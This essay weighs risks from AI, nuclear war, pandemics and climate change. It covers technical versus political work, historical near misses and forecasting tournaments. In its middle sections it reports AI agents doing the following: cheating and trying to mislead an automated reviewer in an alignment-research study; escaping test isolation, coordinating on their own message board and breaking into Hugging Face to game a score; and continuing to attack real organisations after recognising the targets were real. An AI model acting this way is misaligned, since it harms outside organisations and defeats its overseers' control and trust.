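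Even if the community thinks more clearly than others about AI, this shows an absolute advantage, like the programmer's lead over the organiser in both kinds of work. Clear thinking would also help with nuclear strategy or pandemic planning. To establish a comparative advantage, the writer would have to show that rationality helps more with alignment than with those subjects.

The term "technical people" covers too many occupations for the same advice to suit them all. One software engineer who replied to the post had built business software for more than a decade. The engineer thought it "ludicrous" that this experience would transfer to AI research, and expected to have little advantage over a recent graduate. Another member agreed that the engineer could contribute, but would mostly have to learn new skills and would probably earn less.

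How much politics is necessary also depends on how hard alignment is. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* compares three broad approaches: cooperative development, a race for strategic advantage by one side, and a global moratorium. Cooperation works best if alignment is fairly easy and there is plenty of time. A moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is very short, but it is the least feasible of the three. Technical research could therefore help people choose a political strategy by showing how hard alignment is.

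### The case for political thinking

In a talk at an effective altruism conference in Boston, a speaker who works on AI argued that the movement's original skills were no longer enough. Its early members needed to think independently about unfamiliar ideas. Later they needed to build organisations, and they could tolerate failures because most of the benefit came from a few big successes. But a failed start-up mostly harms itself, while a badly designed law can harm a whole country. Once AI safety was influencing governments, he said, the movement's members needed to understand the social and political forces that shape the world over decades, which takes a different kind of thinking from the quantitative analysis that effective altruists do well.

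He used the environmental movement as a warning, claiming that environmentalists made climate change worse by opposing nuclear power and supporting laws that slow down construction. AI safety advocates might likewise concentrate power over AI in a few hands, or write rules that prevent companies from using better safety techniques. He told the audience to discount his stronger claims by about 20%, and he credited environmentalism with directing money to solar power. The comparison shows that an advocate can choose an important problem, have good intentions and still push in the wrong direction. It does not show that political work does more harm than good, and the phase-out of ozone-destroying chemicals is evidence against that broader claim.

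LessWrong members have used similar worries as a reason to stay out of politics. In 2022 a post on the forum proposed that more people leave technical research and try to gain time by slowing AI down. The prevailing answer was that people would do outreach badly and it would backfire. Opinion has since shifted, and MIRI has turned from research towards communications. The worry still matters for the worked example, because the programmer's five units of policy work are worth having only if the work is competent. If clumsy advocacy produced negative units, full specialisation would be right after all, and the best response to the shortage would be to recruit more organisers.

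### Political will as the bottleneck

By 2026, some people in AI safety thought that the world already knew enough to reduce the danger substantially. *Is AI safety the new climate change?* argues that AI safety and climate change are now mainly policy problems, because fixes exist and governments lack the will to apply them. It quotes Buck Shlegeris of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, who said that five years earlier he had expected solving misalignment to require some deep new insight. He now thought that about 40 known measures, none of which seemed very hard, would probably remove much of the problem.

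In mid-2026 the head of a think tank that works with policymakers developed this argument at length. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, since his organisation does the work he wanted people to fund. He cited a rating of AI companies' safety practices in which the best company scored 35%, while a company that copied the best practice of each of its rivals would have scored 59%. Companies could therefore improve a great deal without new research, but competition discouraged them, so he wanted governments to make them improve. In his experience, many senior policymakers had never had a serious conversation about losing control of AI.

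He thought researchers' habits made them bad at correcting this. Researchers value new ideas, but policymakers tend to act only after hearing the same message many times from independent people. Even the best persuasion methods have small effects. One study found that ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, so he expected almost nothing from a single meeting with an official. Funders who refuse to support a second group because another already covers the same institution may be applying a rule that works for research but not for politics.

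He also considered several objections. Early laws might lock in bad rules, advocates might lose the trust that gives technical experts access to policymakers, and a serious accident might create political will without the advocates' help. He replied to the last objection that an accident leads to regulation only if people already understand what it means and have a proposal ready. That is plausible, but it supports preparing for an accident more clearly than it supports his hope of persuading governments before one.

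His argument is strongest for systems that companies already know how to make safer. He conceded that nobody knows how to confidently align a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. A community worried mainly about superintelligence can accept all his claims about neglected safety measures and still consider technical research essential.

### How much political will might be worth

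Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, estimated in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) how the danger of an AI takeover varies with the effort people make to prevent it. His best case, Plan A, is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes Plan C as a scenario in which a responsible company leads its competitors by one to twelve months and is willing to make large sacrifices for safety. In Plan D, a small team inside a company, perhaps ten people, works on safety with limited computing power and little support. Plan E involves almost no effort.

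Greenblatt put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. By July 2026 he had raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19% and left Plan D at about 45%. The reduction in risk from moving from Plan D to Plan A therefore fell from about 38 percentage points to about 26, which is still more than half of the risk under Plan D.

These figures are one researcher's judgements, and they don't cover how easily anyone could bring Plan A about. If a political campaign raised the chance of moving from Plan D to Plan A by one percentage point, it would lower the risk by 0.26 percentage points on the revised figures. Technical work would match that by lowering the risk under Plan D from 45% to 44.74%. Nobody has measured either effect, so people who accept all of Greenblatt's figures could still disagree about whether to do political or technical work.

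Greenblatt recommended putting most effort into Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the leaders and staff of AI companies. His original estimates help explain why. Moving from Plan E to Plan D would cut the risk by 30 percentage points without a treaty, by getting a few competent people inside each company to do safety work. People with technical training can clearly do some of this work, though they still need managers to give them computing power and act on their findings.

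Plan A would also need technical work. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026, describes how decisive action by the American and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks alignment is probably solvable given enough time, but that the current path will not provide it. If he is right, neither a delay without alignment research nor research that companies had no time to apply would achieve much. This resembles the case in which only the smaller total counts.

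### Technical skills outside AI

Technical people have also contributed to arms control. After President Eisenhower proposed technical talks on a nuclear test ban in 1958, American and Soviet scientists agreed on a system for detecting tests, according to the Hoover Institution. The agreement gave diplomats something to negotiate about but did not settle the matter. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a history of American dealings with rival powers, describes a moratorium on testing that held for nearly three years until the Soviet Union resumed tests in September 1961. Doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and competition for public opinion troubled the negotiations throughout, and better seismology could have helped only with the doubts about verification.

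An agreement on AI would raise similar problems, since each side would want to know what the other was training. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by a staff member at METR, which tests AI systems, describes METR's job as building a prototype of the auditing that such an agreement could use. People who understand how companies train AI have a clear advantage in this work. It is part of AI governance, but a programmer could do much of it without negotiating with anyone.

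Some biosecurity work is close to programming. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, which takes software and data as well as biology. But by mid-2026 governments had still not made screening compulsory, although experts had recommended it for years. More programmers could improve the software without making screening compulsory. In energy research, technical people can help make clean power cheaper and so reduce the need for political sacrifice, but a battery engineer is better placed to do this than a web developer.

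There is therefore work for some technical people on each known threat. The argument from comparative advantage is also weaker for a student who has not yet specialised than for an established machine-learning researcher, because the student gives up much less by choosing biology. A young community that recruits many students is freer to choose its skills than the argument implies.

### Automating alignment research

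Comparative advantage also changes when machines can do part of the work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research without human guidance. Two of the three work with Anthropic, one of them as a fellow, and the agents ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers chose ten failures that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests.

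For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed ways of retraining a small AI model, ran the training and shared the results. The agents could see their scores on three to five tests, but the researchers kept another test hidden. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten failures, the agents' top method improved the model's score on the hidden test. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

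Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and together they covered seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a team of five used roughly $130 of model time to reach that point, excluding the cost of the computers that did the training. Eight hours of a human researcher's time cost $1,200.

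Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison gave the agents an advantage. The humans could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed, whereas the agents tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best. With that many attempts, some of their lead will be luck. The human volunteers may also have been weaker than the best researchers at AI companies. A second experiment is harder to explain away. The researchers compared 30 new runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no clear difference.

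The complete system was also only partly successful, closing just 23% and 29% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score in two comparisons on sycophancy. In a separate trial, a slightly weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment test, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after full training. The early version had already received some alignment-related training before the agent began.

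The researchers detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the automated reviewer. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating. They warn that an agent that pursued high scores more persistently might hide its cheating better.

If results like these hold up, human skill at running well-defined alignment experiments will become less scarce. Suppose AI agents add ten units of technical work to what the programmer and organiser produce together, and only the smaller of the technical and policy totals counts. The programmer should then spend the whole year on policy, which would give ten technical units and nine policy units. The think-tank head expected such a change, arguing that AI would speed up research but could not by itself produce agreement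 between people, so political work would limit progress even more.

But the ten added units are useful only if they are the right kind of technical work. The agents improved scores on tests that humans had chosen and checked. They had no score to improve for failures without a test, including those that have not yet appeared and those that show up only over days of independent work. Somebody has to notice such failures, work out how to measure them and judge whether a high score means what it seems to mean. Some people in AI safety doubt that AI can take over this work, because a system clever enough to do it might already be too dangerous to trust. If they are right, automation makes ordinary alignment researchers easier to replace but leaves the hardest technical work to humans.

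## The historical record: harm and near misses from each threat

Nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change have all killed people, but none has come close to killing everyone, so we can know what harm a threat has done without knowing whether it could cause extinction. AI also acquired a record in 2026, when agents built by several companies broke into other organisations' computers without permission.

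### Nuclear war

Nuclear attacks destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 and Nagasaki three days later. The historian Alex Wellerstein compared the published estimates in 2020 and found that they cluster around two combined death tolls for the cities, 110,000 and 210,000. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since, so evidence about how a nuclear war might start comes largely from crises and false alarms.

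On 9 November 1979, data from a simulated attack entered the live warning system at NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada. Screens there, at the Pentagon and at the headquarters that controlled American bombers and missiles showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Missile crews received a preliminary warning. Fighter aircraft took off, as did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found that they had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes. NORAD later built a separate site for such tests.

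The second alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people. Shortly after midnight, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm. He later explained that he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, that ground radar showed nothing, and that he did not trust the new system. Investigators concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false alarm.

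In 1979 other sensors showed that the warning was false, while in 1983 much depended on Petrov's judgement. But he had no authority to launch anything, and the officers above him might also have disbelieved the warning, so nobody can say how close the world came to war. Smaller alarms were common. In a 1980 report, Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted about 150 in the American system over 18 months. Four of these alarms put bomber and missile crews on higher alert.

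Treaties reduced some of this danger by capping the number of weapons and letting each side check the other's. The last one between the United States and Russia, New START, limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range weapons (Drozdenko, 2026, *The United States and Russia Can't Give Up on Arms Control Now*). It expired on 5 February 2026, and no binding limit replaced it. Russia had offered to observe the main limits for another year without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but apparently did not reply to the offer before the treaty expired, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

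On the day New START expired, Trump called for a new and better treaty. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations towards one that month. The Council on Foreign Relations was slightly more hopeful, citing reports that the US and Russia had agreed to keep talking, but it still expected both to deploy more weapons. Nuclear weapons, the best understood of the known threats, therefore became less constrained in the same year that AI agents began to make news.

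### Pandemics

The World Health Organization estimates that Covid-19 caused 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 (range 13.3 to 16.6 million). Excess deaths are deaths beyond the number expected from earlier years, so they include people who died of other causes because hospitals were full. The estimate is almost three times the 5.4 million Covid-19 deaths that countries reported for those two years.

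Laboratories have released dangerous viruses, though scientists still dispute whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory or from animals. In the spring of 2004 a graduate student fell ill after working at China's national virology institute in Beijing, where researchers studied SARS, a related virus that had killed almost 800 people the year before. She travelled by train between Beijing and her home province of Anhui. Her mother caught the virus and died. A nurse who treated the student caught it and passed it to five more people, and a second researcher at the institute was infected separately. Health officials isolated hundreds of contacts, and the outbreak ended with nine cases and one death. Investigators suspected that the source was a batch of virus that staff wrongly believed they had inactivated.

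SARS spreads mainly from people who are visibly ill, which makes it fairly easy to contain. The same mistake with a virus that spreads before symptoms appear could have caused an outbreak that was much harder to contain.

### Climate change

According to an annual assessment led by the climate scientist Piers Forster, the world was 1.24°C warmer on average in 2015–2024 than in 1850–1900, and human activity caused about 1.22°C of that warming. Deaths are harder to attribute to climate change because death certificates don't list it as the cause. Researchers instead estimate how many people die at each temperature in a given place, then use climate models to work out how hot the place would have been without human emissions.

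Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues (2021) attributed 37% of warm-season heat deaths at 732 locations in 43 countries to human-caused warming. The *Lancet Countdown*, a yearly review of climate and health, estimates that heat killed about 546,000 people a year worldwide in 2012–2021. If the 37% held everywhere, climate change would account for roughly 200,000 of those deaths a year. This calculation is crude because the two studies cover different places and years, and it ignores the deaths from cold that warming has prevented. In 2024, the biologist Colin Carlson extended an older World Health Organization method, which covers malnutrition, diarrhoea and malaria among other causes, and estimated that climate change had caused about four million deaths since 2000.

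No official body has settled on a figure, and both estimates leave out many ways heat, drought and storms can kill. They suggest that climate change has killed fewer people in a quarter of a century than Covid-19 did in two years, though climate change, unlike the pandemic, is still getting worse.

### AI agents in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It ran them in isolated environments, with some safeguards switched off, as agents, which are programs that take many actions on their own to complete a task. OpenAI's technical report describes how the agents got out onto the internet and, without being told to, broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, between 11 and 13 July.

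Two staff members from METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made themselves. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scoring worked. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment, but carried on.

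The investigators warn that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, and that their data missed a small part of the activity. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR says that any important redactions are disclosed in the report.

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets its customers use, but the company was still checking whether the intruders had reached customers' data. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. None of this helped the agents, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), because the scoring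 system did not include the check they were trying to defeat.

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed some of the holes and resumed testing three days later. It did not discover the break-in until 19–20 July, after Hugging Face had announced it.

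The news led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had broken into three real organisations during six of those runs. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

In the most serious case, a model took credentials, reached a database containing several hundred rows of an organisation's data, and carried on after recognising that the target was real. Another model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's systems. The third model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational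 failure than an alignment failure, and says it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own.

More cases emerged in the autumn. An OpenAI agent reached non-public files on an Australian government portal for health statistics, though The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that investigators found no patient records among them. An outside investigation traced OpenAI's agents to 55 sites, where they collected mostly public data, according to Smalley's *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (2026). Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by late September, and that some had to clean up pages that agents had altered. California has since sued the company. The attorney general alleges that 80 incidents showed a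 "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, but the allegation has not yet been tested in court.

None of the companies has reported a death or an injury. Human hackers have done far more damage. The White House put the cost of NotPetya, a Russian cyberattack in 2017, at about $10bn.

### The limits of historical frequency

Records like these are good evidence of how things go wrong. The 1979 alarm showed that a training exercise can look like a war, and the Beijing outbreak showed that one careless laboratory can start a chain of infection. Such records can also indicate how often small failures happen. Anthropic's six runs amount to about one run in 23,500, although that rate reflects a particular mistake in the setup and is a poor guide to other conditions. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that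 a security firm listed 59 incidents of harmful actions by AI agents between July 2025 and September 2026. The list includes only incidents that became public, and fewer than a quarter of the disclosures fully explained the cause.

The absence of a large disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 3.6% every year since 1945, the world would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of avoiding it for 81 years. The record therefore cannot rule out an annual risk that most people would find intolerable.

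Extinction poses a further difficulty because nobody would be left to record it. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called the resulting gap in the record the "anthropic shadow". Suppose somebody thinks the risk of extinction since 1945 was equally likely to have been 1% or 90%. Either way, anyone alive to ask the question will find that humanity survived. If survival is therefore no evidence, the two figures remain equally likely, but if it counts as ordinary evidence, the 1% figure becomes about 91% likely, because survival was much more probable under it. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, defends treating survival as ordinary evidence, which has the advantage of not requiring people to ignore something they have learned. Even so, surviving AI systems that were too weak to cause extinction is no evidence about systems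 that might be strong enough.

Researchers can sometimes extrapolate from small events to large ones. Marani and colleagues (2021) fitted a curve to four centuries of epidemics, from minor outbreaks to the influenza of 1918, which gives some basis for estimating how often severe pandemics occur. The curve is based on natural diseases, so an engineered one could differ greatly from what it predicts. The AI incidents span about a year and include no deaths, so researchers can't fit a similar curve to them. AI systems also change so quickly that last year's rate of incidents may not predict next year's well.

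For each threat, extinction would require at least one step that has never happened:

| Threat | The step without a precedent | Evidence about that step |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Smoke from burning cities ruins harvests for years, and no group of survivors recovers | Climate models, partly checked against volcanic eruptions and large wildfires |
| Pandemics | A disease reaches and kills even isolated populations | Experiments that made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets; a fungus that wiped out dozens of amphibian species |
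| Climate change | Warming goes far beyond what people can adapt to, or sets off another catastrophe | Climate models and the geological record of hotter periods |
| AI | Systems become able to defeat every human attempt to stop them, and act on it | Tests of capability and behaviour, and arguments about how both will develop |

### Whether AI is now a known threat

After Anthropic's disclosure, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two cases in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, but that the risk was "no longer hypothetical". That is a fair description of the risk that an AI agent will break into somebody's systems, which is the one the firm meant. Yudkowsky worries about a much larger danger, and only some of the assumptions behind it now have direct support.

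The Hugging Face attack showed that AI systems would get around their restrictions outside a contrived experiment, and that large numbers of them would cooperate without instructions. Before 2026 a sceptic could reasonably doubt both. The attack also showed that a leading company could overlook such behaviour for weeks. It is stronger evidence than the video-game system that kept heading to the right even when researchers had moved its coin, because the agents did real damage to a company that had no part in the test.

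The attack supports the final step much less. The agents were trying to pass a test, misunderstood how it worked, and got in one another's way. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they wanted power for its own sake or could have kept it once people intervened. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, says it might be the last one people get. That claim depends on a forecast that later systems will be more capable and better at hiding what they do. The forecast may be right, but the attack doesn't prove it, just as Petrov's false alarm doesn't prove that a nuclear war would kill everyone.

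Limited loss of control over AI is therefore a known danger, while extinction from AI remains an inference. Extinction from nuclear war, engineered disease or extreme warming is also an inference, so critics cannot dismiss AI merely because its worst outcome has no precedent. They have a stronger case about catastrophes that fall short of extinction. Thousands of nuclear weapons already exist, and we can estimate from Hiroshima what a few hundred of them would do to cities, but we cannot make a comparable estimate for AI from the damage at Hugging Face.

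## Forecasts: estimated probabilities of catastrophe

Past disasters cannot show how likely extinction is, so estimates rely on judgement. The best-known are in Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), where he estimated the chance that each threat would cause an existential catastrophe by about 2120. He gave AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics 1 in 10,000. He put the total risk at 1 in 6, so AI accounted for more than half of it.

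His low figure for nuclear war reflects his confidence that humanity would recover from one. He considered a full-scale nuclear war fifty times as likely as an existential catastrophe caused by one, so he must have put the chance of such a war at about 5%. On his figures, AI is twice as likely to cause an existential catastrophe as a full-scale nuclear war is to happen at all. One commenter on the EA Forum complained that these numbers had given effective altruists a justification for dismissing nuclear war, and found it odd that a war could matter so much less because it would kill 90% of people instead of everyone.

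### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether a large group could agree on such figures. It recruited 89 "superforecasters", who had been among the most accurate in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other relevant subjects.

From June to October the participants worked through four stages. They made forecasts alone, then joined teams, where they exchanged arguments, revised their answers and wrote up the best case for the team's forecast and reasons for a higher or lower one. The institute paid prizes for good explanations. It could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so for questions beyond 2030 it used *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for correctly predicting the forecasts of the other superforecasters and experts.

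The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, which would now mean over 800 million deaths. It defined extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The table gives the median answers for the period up to 2100. The specialists in each row are people who work on that threat, except in the last row, which covers all the experts.

| Threat | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists |
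|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |

The totals come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, and the nuclear figures come from the institute's summary of its nuclear forecasts. The AI figures come from Hadshar, who wrote up that part of the results with the institute. The specialists' 3% for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen is less certain because it comes from a personal blog post, *How Likely Is A Catastrophe Or Extinction Level Event?* (2023), which also gives the experts' total as about 29% instead of the institute's 20%.

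The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but AI five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their median extinction forecast for each risk by their median catastrophe forecast suggests that they expected roughly one AI catastrophe in six to end in extinction, but only about one nuclear catastrophe in 54. The specialists ranked AI first for both outcomes.

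Experts surveyed by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom in 2008 put the chance that nuclear wars would kill a billion people by 2100 at 10%, and the chance that superintelligent AI would do so at 5%. They put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% from nuclear war and 5% from AI.

The superforecasters are a better guide to the ranking than the specialists, because largely the same superforecasters judged every threat. The specialist medians come from about 30 people on AI, 13 on nuclear weapons and only 7 on pathogens, so an unusually alarmed group could raise the ranking of its own threat. This does not seem to have happened with nuclear catastrophe, since experts from other fields also gave 8%. But the nuclear specialists' estimate for extinction was about three times that of the other experts.

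The pathogen figures are the weakest. According to its summary of the biological forecasts, the institute collected them only through surveys, without debate, because it feared that a written discussion of how a pathogen could kill so many people might spread dangerous ideas. Eight of the 14 biological experts it recruited were graduate students. Forecasters did discuss smaller natural epidemics. Several teams noted that the historical record implied a 20–24% chance of one killing more than 1% of humanity by 2100, but most forecasters gave lower estimates because of vaccines, antibiotics and better public health.

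The superforecasters' estimate for extinction from nuclear war is close to Ord's 0.1%, but Ord's estimate is 26 times theirs for AI and 330 times theirs for engineered pandemics. Some of the difference arises because Ord includes catastrophes that leave survivors and covers a period twenty years longer, but this is also true for nuclear war, where the estimates are close. The large disagreements are about the two threats for which Thorstad considers the evidence weakest.

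The institute also asked participants how they would divide among the threats an extra $10,000, the time of 100 new researchers, and $50bn in a world that spent nothing on preventing catastrophes. Both groups gave AI the largest share every time, except that in the survey after the tournament the superforecasters gave nuclear risk the largest share of the $50bn and AI the second largest. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters thought nuclear risk deserved more money overall but that AI was underfunded at the time. They could therefore agree with the rationalists about prioritizing AI without being as alarmed about it.

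### Why discussion changed so few minds

Scott Alexander describes in *The Extinction Tournament* the hope that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead the two groups to converge on good predictions, but in most cases they did not converge. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments.

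Some of the reasons were practical. Participants later recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous people, reading hastily written notes and waiting more than a week for replies. One spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Many of the experts also arrived with settled opinions. About 42% had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, so the "expert" figures partly reflect the views of a movement that already worried about AI.

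Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and pathogens. This suggests that people already had general beliefs about how fragile the world is, which arguments about AI alone were unlikely to change.

The two sides also disagreed about when AGI would arrive, but that explains only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who answered raised their median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%.

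The institute then ran a smaller and more intensive project with 22 people. Those who worried about AI put the chance that it would cause extinction by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics at about 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand one another's arguments, but hardly changed their estimates. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds. Learning the answer to the best of these would, in expectation, narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

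One such question was whether an independent body such as METR would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said such a finding would raise their estimate of the probability of extinction tenfold, to 1%. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face did not meet that standard.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, to a broader set of disasters within the next thousand years that included AI wiping out half of humanity. Many of the sceptics apparently thought the danger was real but further off. That is a reason to do some alignment research now, but a weaker reason to put it ahead of threats that could strike next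 year.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the outcomes. Superforecasters had given the actual results on four tests of AI progress an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given them 24.6%. The biggest surprise came in July 2025, when AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and specialists 8.6%.

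By contrast, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. In 2024, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median specialist 600,000. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50 respectively. Across all the settled questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed no change or that the current trend would continue.

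The institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions and their beliefs about long-term risk. The superforecasters' poor record on AI casts doubt on one reason for their low estimates of its danger, that powerful AI was far away, but it does not show that the estimates were too low. Even when they assumed AGI by 2070, their estimate rose only to 1%. A much earlier date would leave more time for things to go wrong, but faster progress alone would probably not raise their estimate to Ord's 10%.

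In 2026 the institute said recent test results suggested that the median expert in a newer set of forecasts was still substantially underestimating AI progress. Forecasts that rely on slow progress therefore deserve less weight than they did in 2022, whichever side makes them.

Reciprocal scoring, which ranks forecasters by how well they predict other people's answers, is another way to decide whom to trust, and it favours the sceptics. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.088%, and the top five AI specialists put it at 0.24%. But Hadshar warns that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting one another. They are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their scores may reflect familiarity with one another's views more than insight.

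Other skilled forecasters disagree with them. Samotsvety, a forecasting team with a strong record, surveyed 13 of its members and put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. A takeover might not kill a tenth of humanity, so this figure is not directly comparable with the tournament's 2.13%, but the differing definitions probably don't account for the whole gap.

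### Estimates built step by step

Some people try to make their judgements easier to check by estimating the probability of each step towards a disaster and multiplying the results. For AI, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build systems that plan and understand their situation by 2070, and an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to use them. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones, and a 65% chance that some of the dangerous systems would seek power in ways that did more than $1 trillion of damage. The product is about 14%, and further steps brought his estimate for an existential catastrophe to 5%.

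The method makes disagreements easier to locate but does not resolve them. Raising each of Carlsmith's four figures by ten percentage points would raise the overall estimate to 25%, and lowering each by ten would reduce it to 6%.

A contributor to the EA Forum applied the same approach to nuclear war in 2024 and reached an annual extinction risk of 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about one in 170 billion. He multiplied three probabilities:

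- 1.31% is the annual chance that somebody detonates a nuclear weapon in war. He derived it from the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users gave a 29% chance of this happening before 2050.
- 4.22% is the chance that the world then cannot produce enough food. He simulated how many weapons would explode, how many would hit cities and how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere. He assumed that food would run short at about 84 million tonnes of soot, even if people shared it equally and ate the crops now fed to animals.
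- One in a million is the chance that such a shortage causes extinction. He chose it because a typical mammal species lasts about a million years.

These give 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰. He then took the geometric mean (the square root of the product) of that result and a much lower figure, 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴, based on the death tolls of past wars. This reduced his estimate by a further factor of 93.

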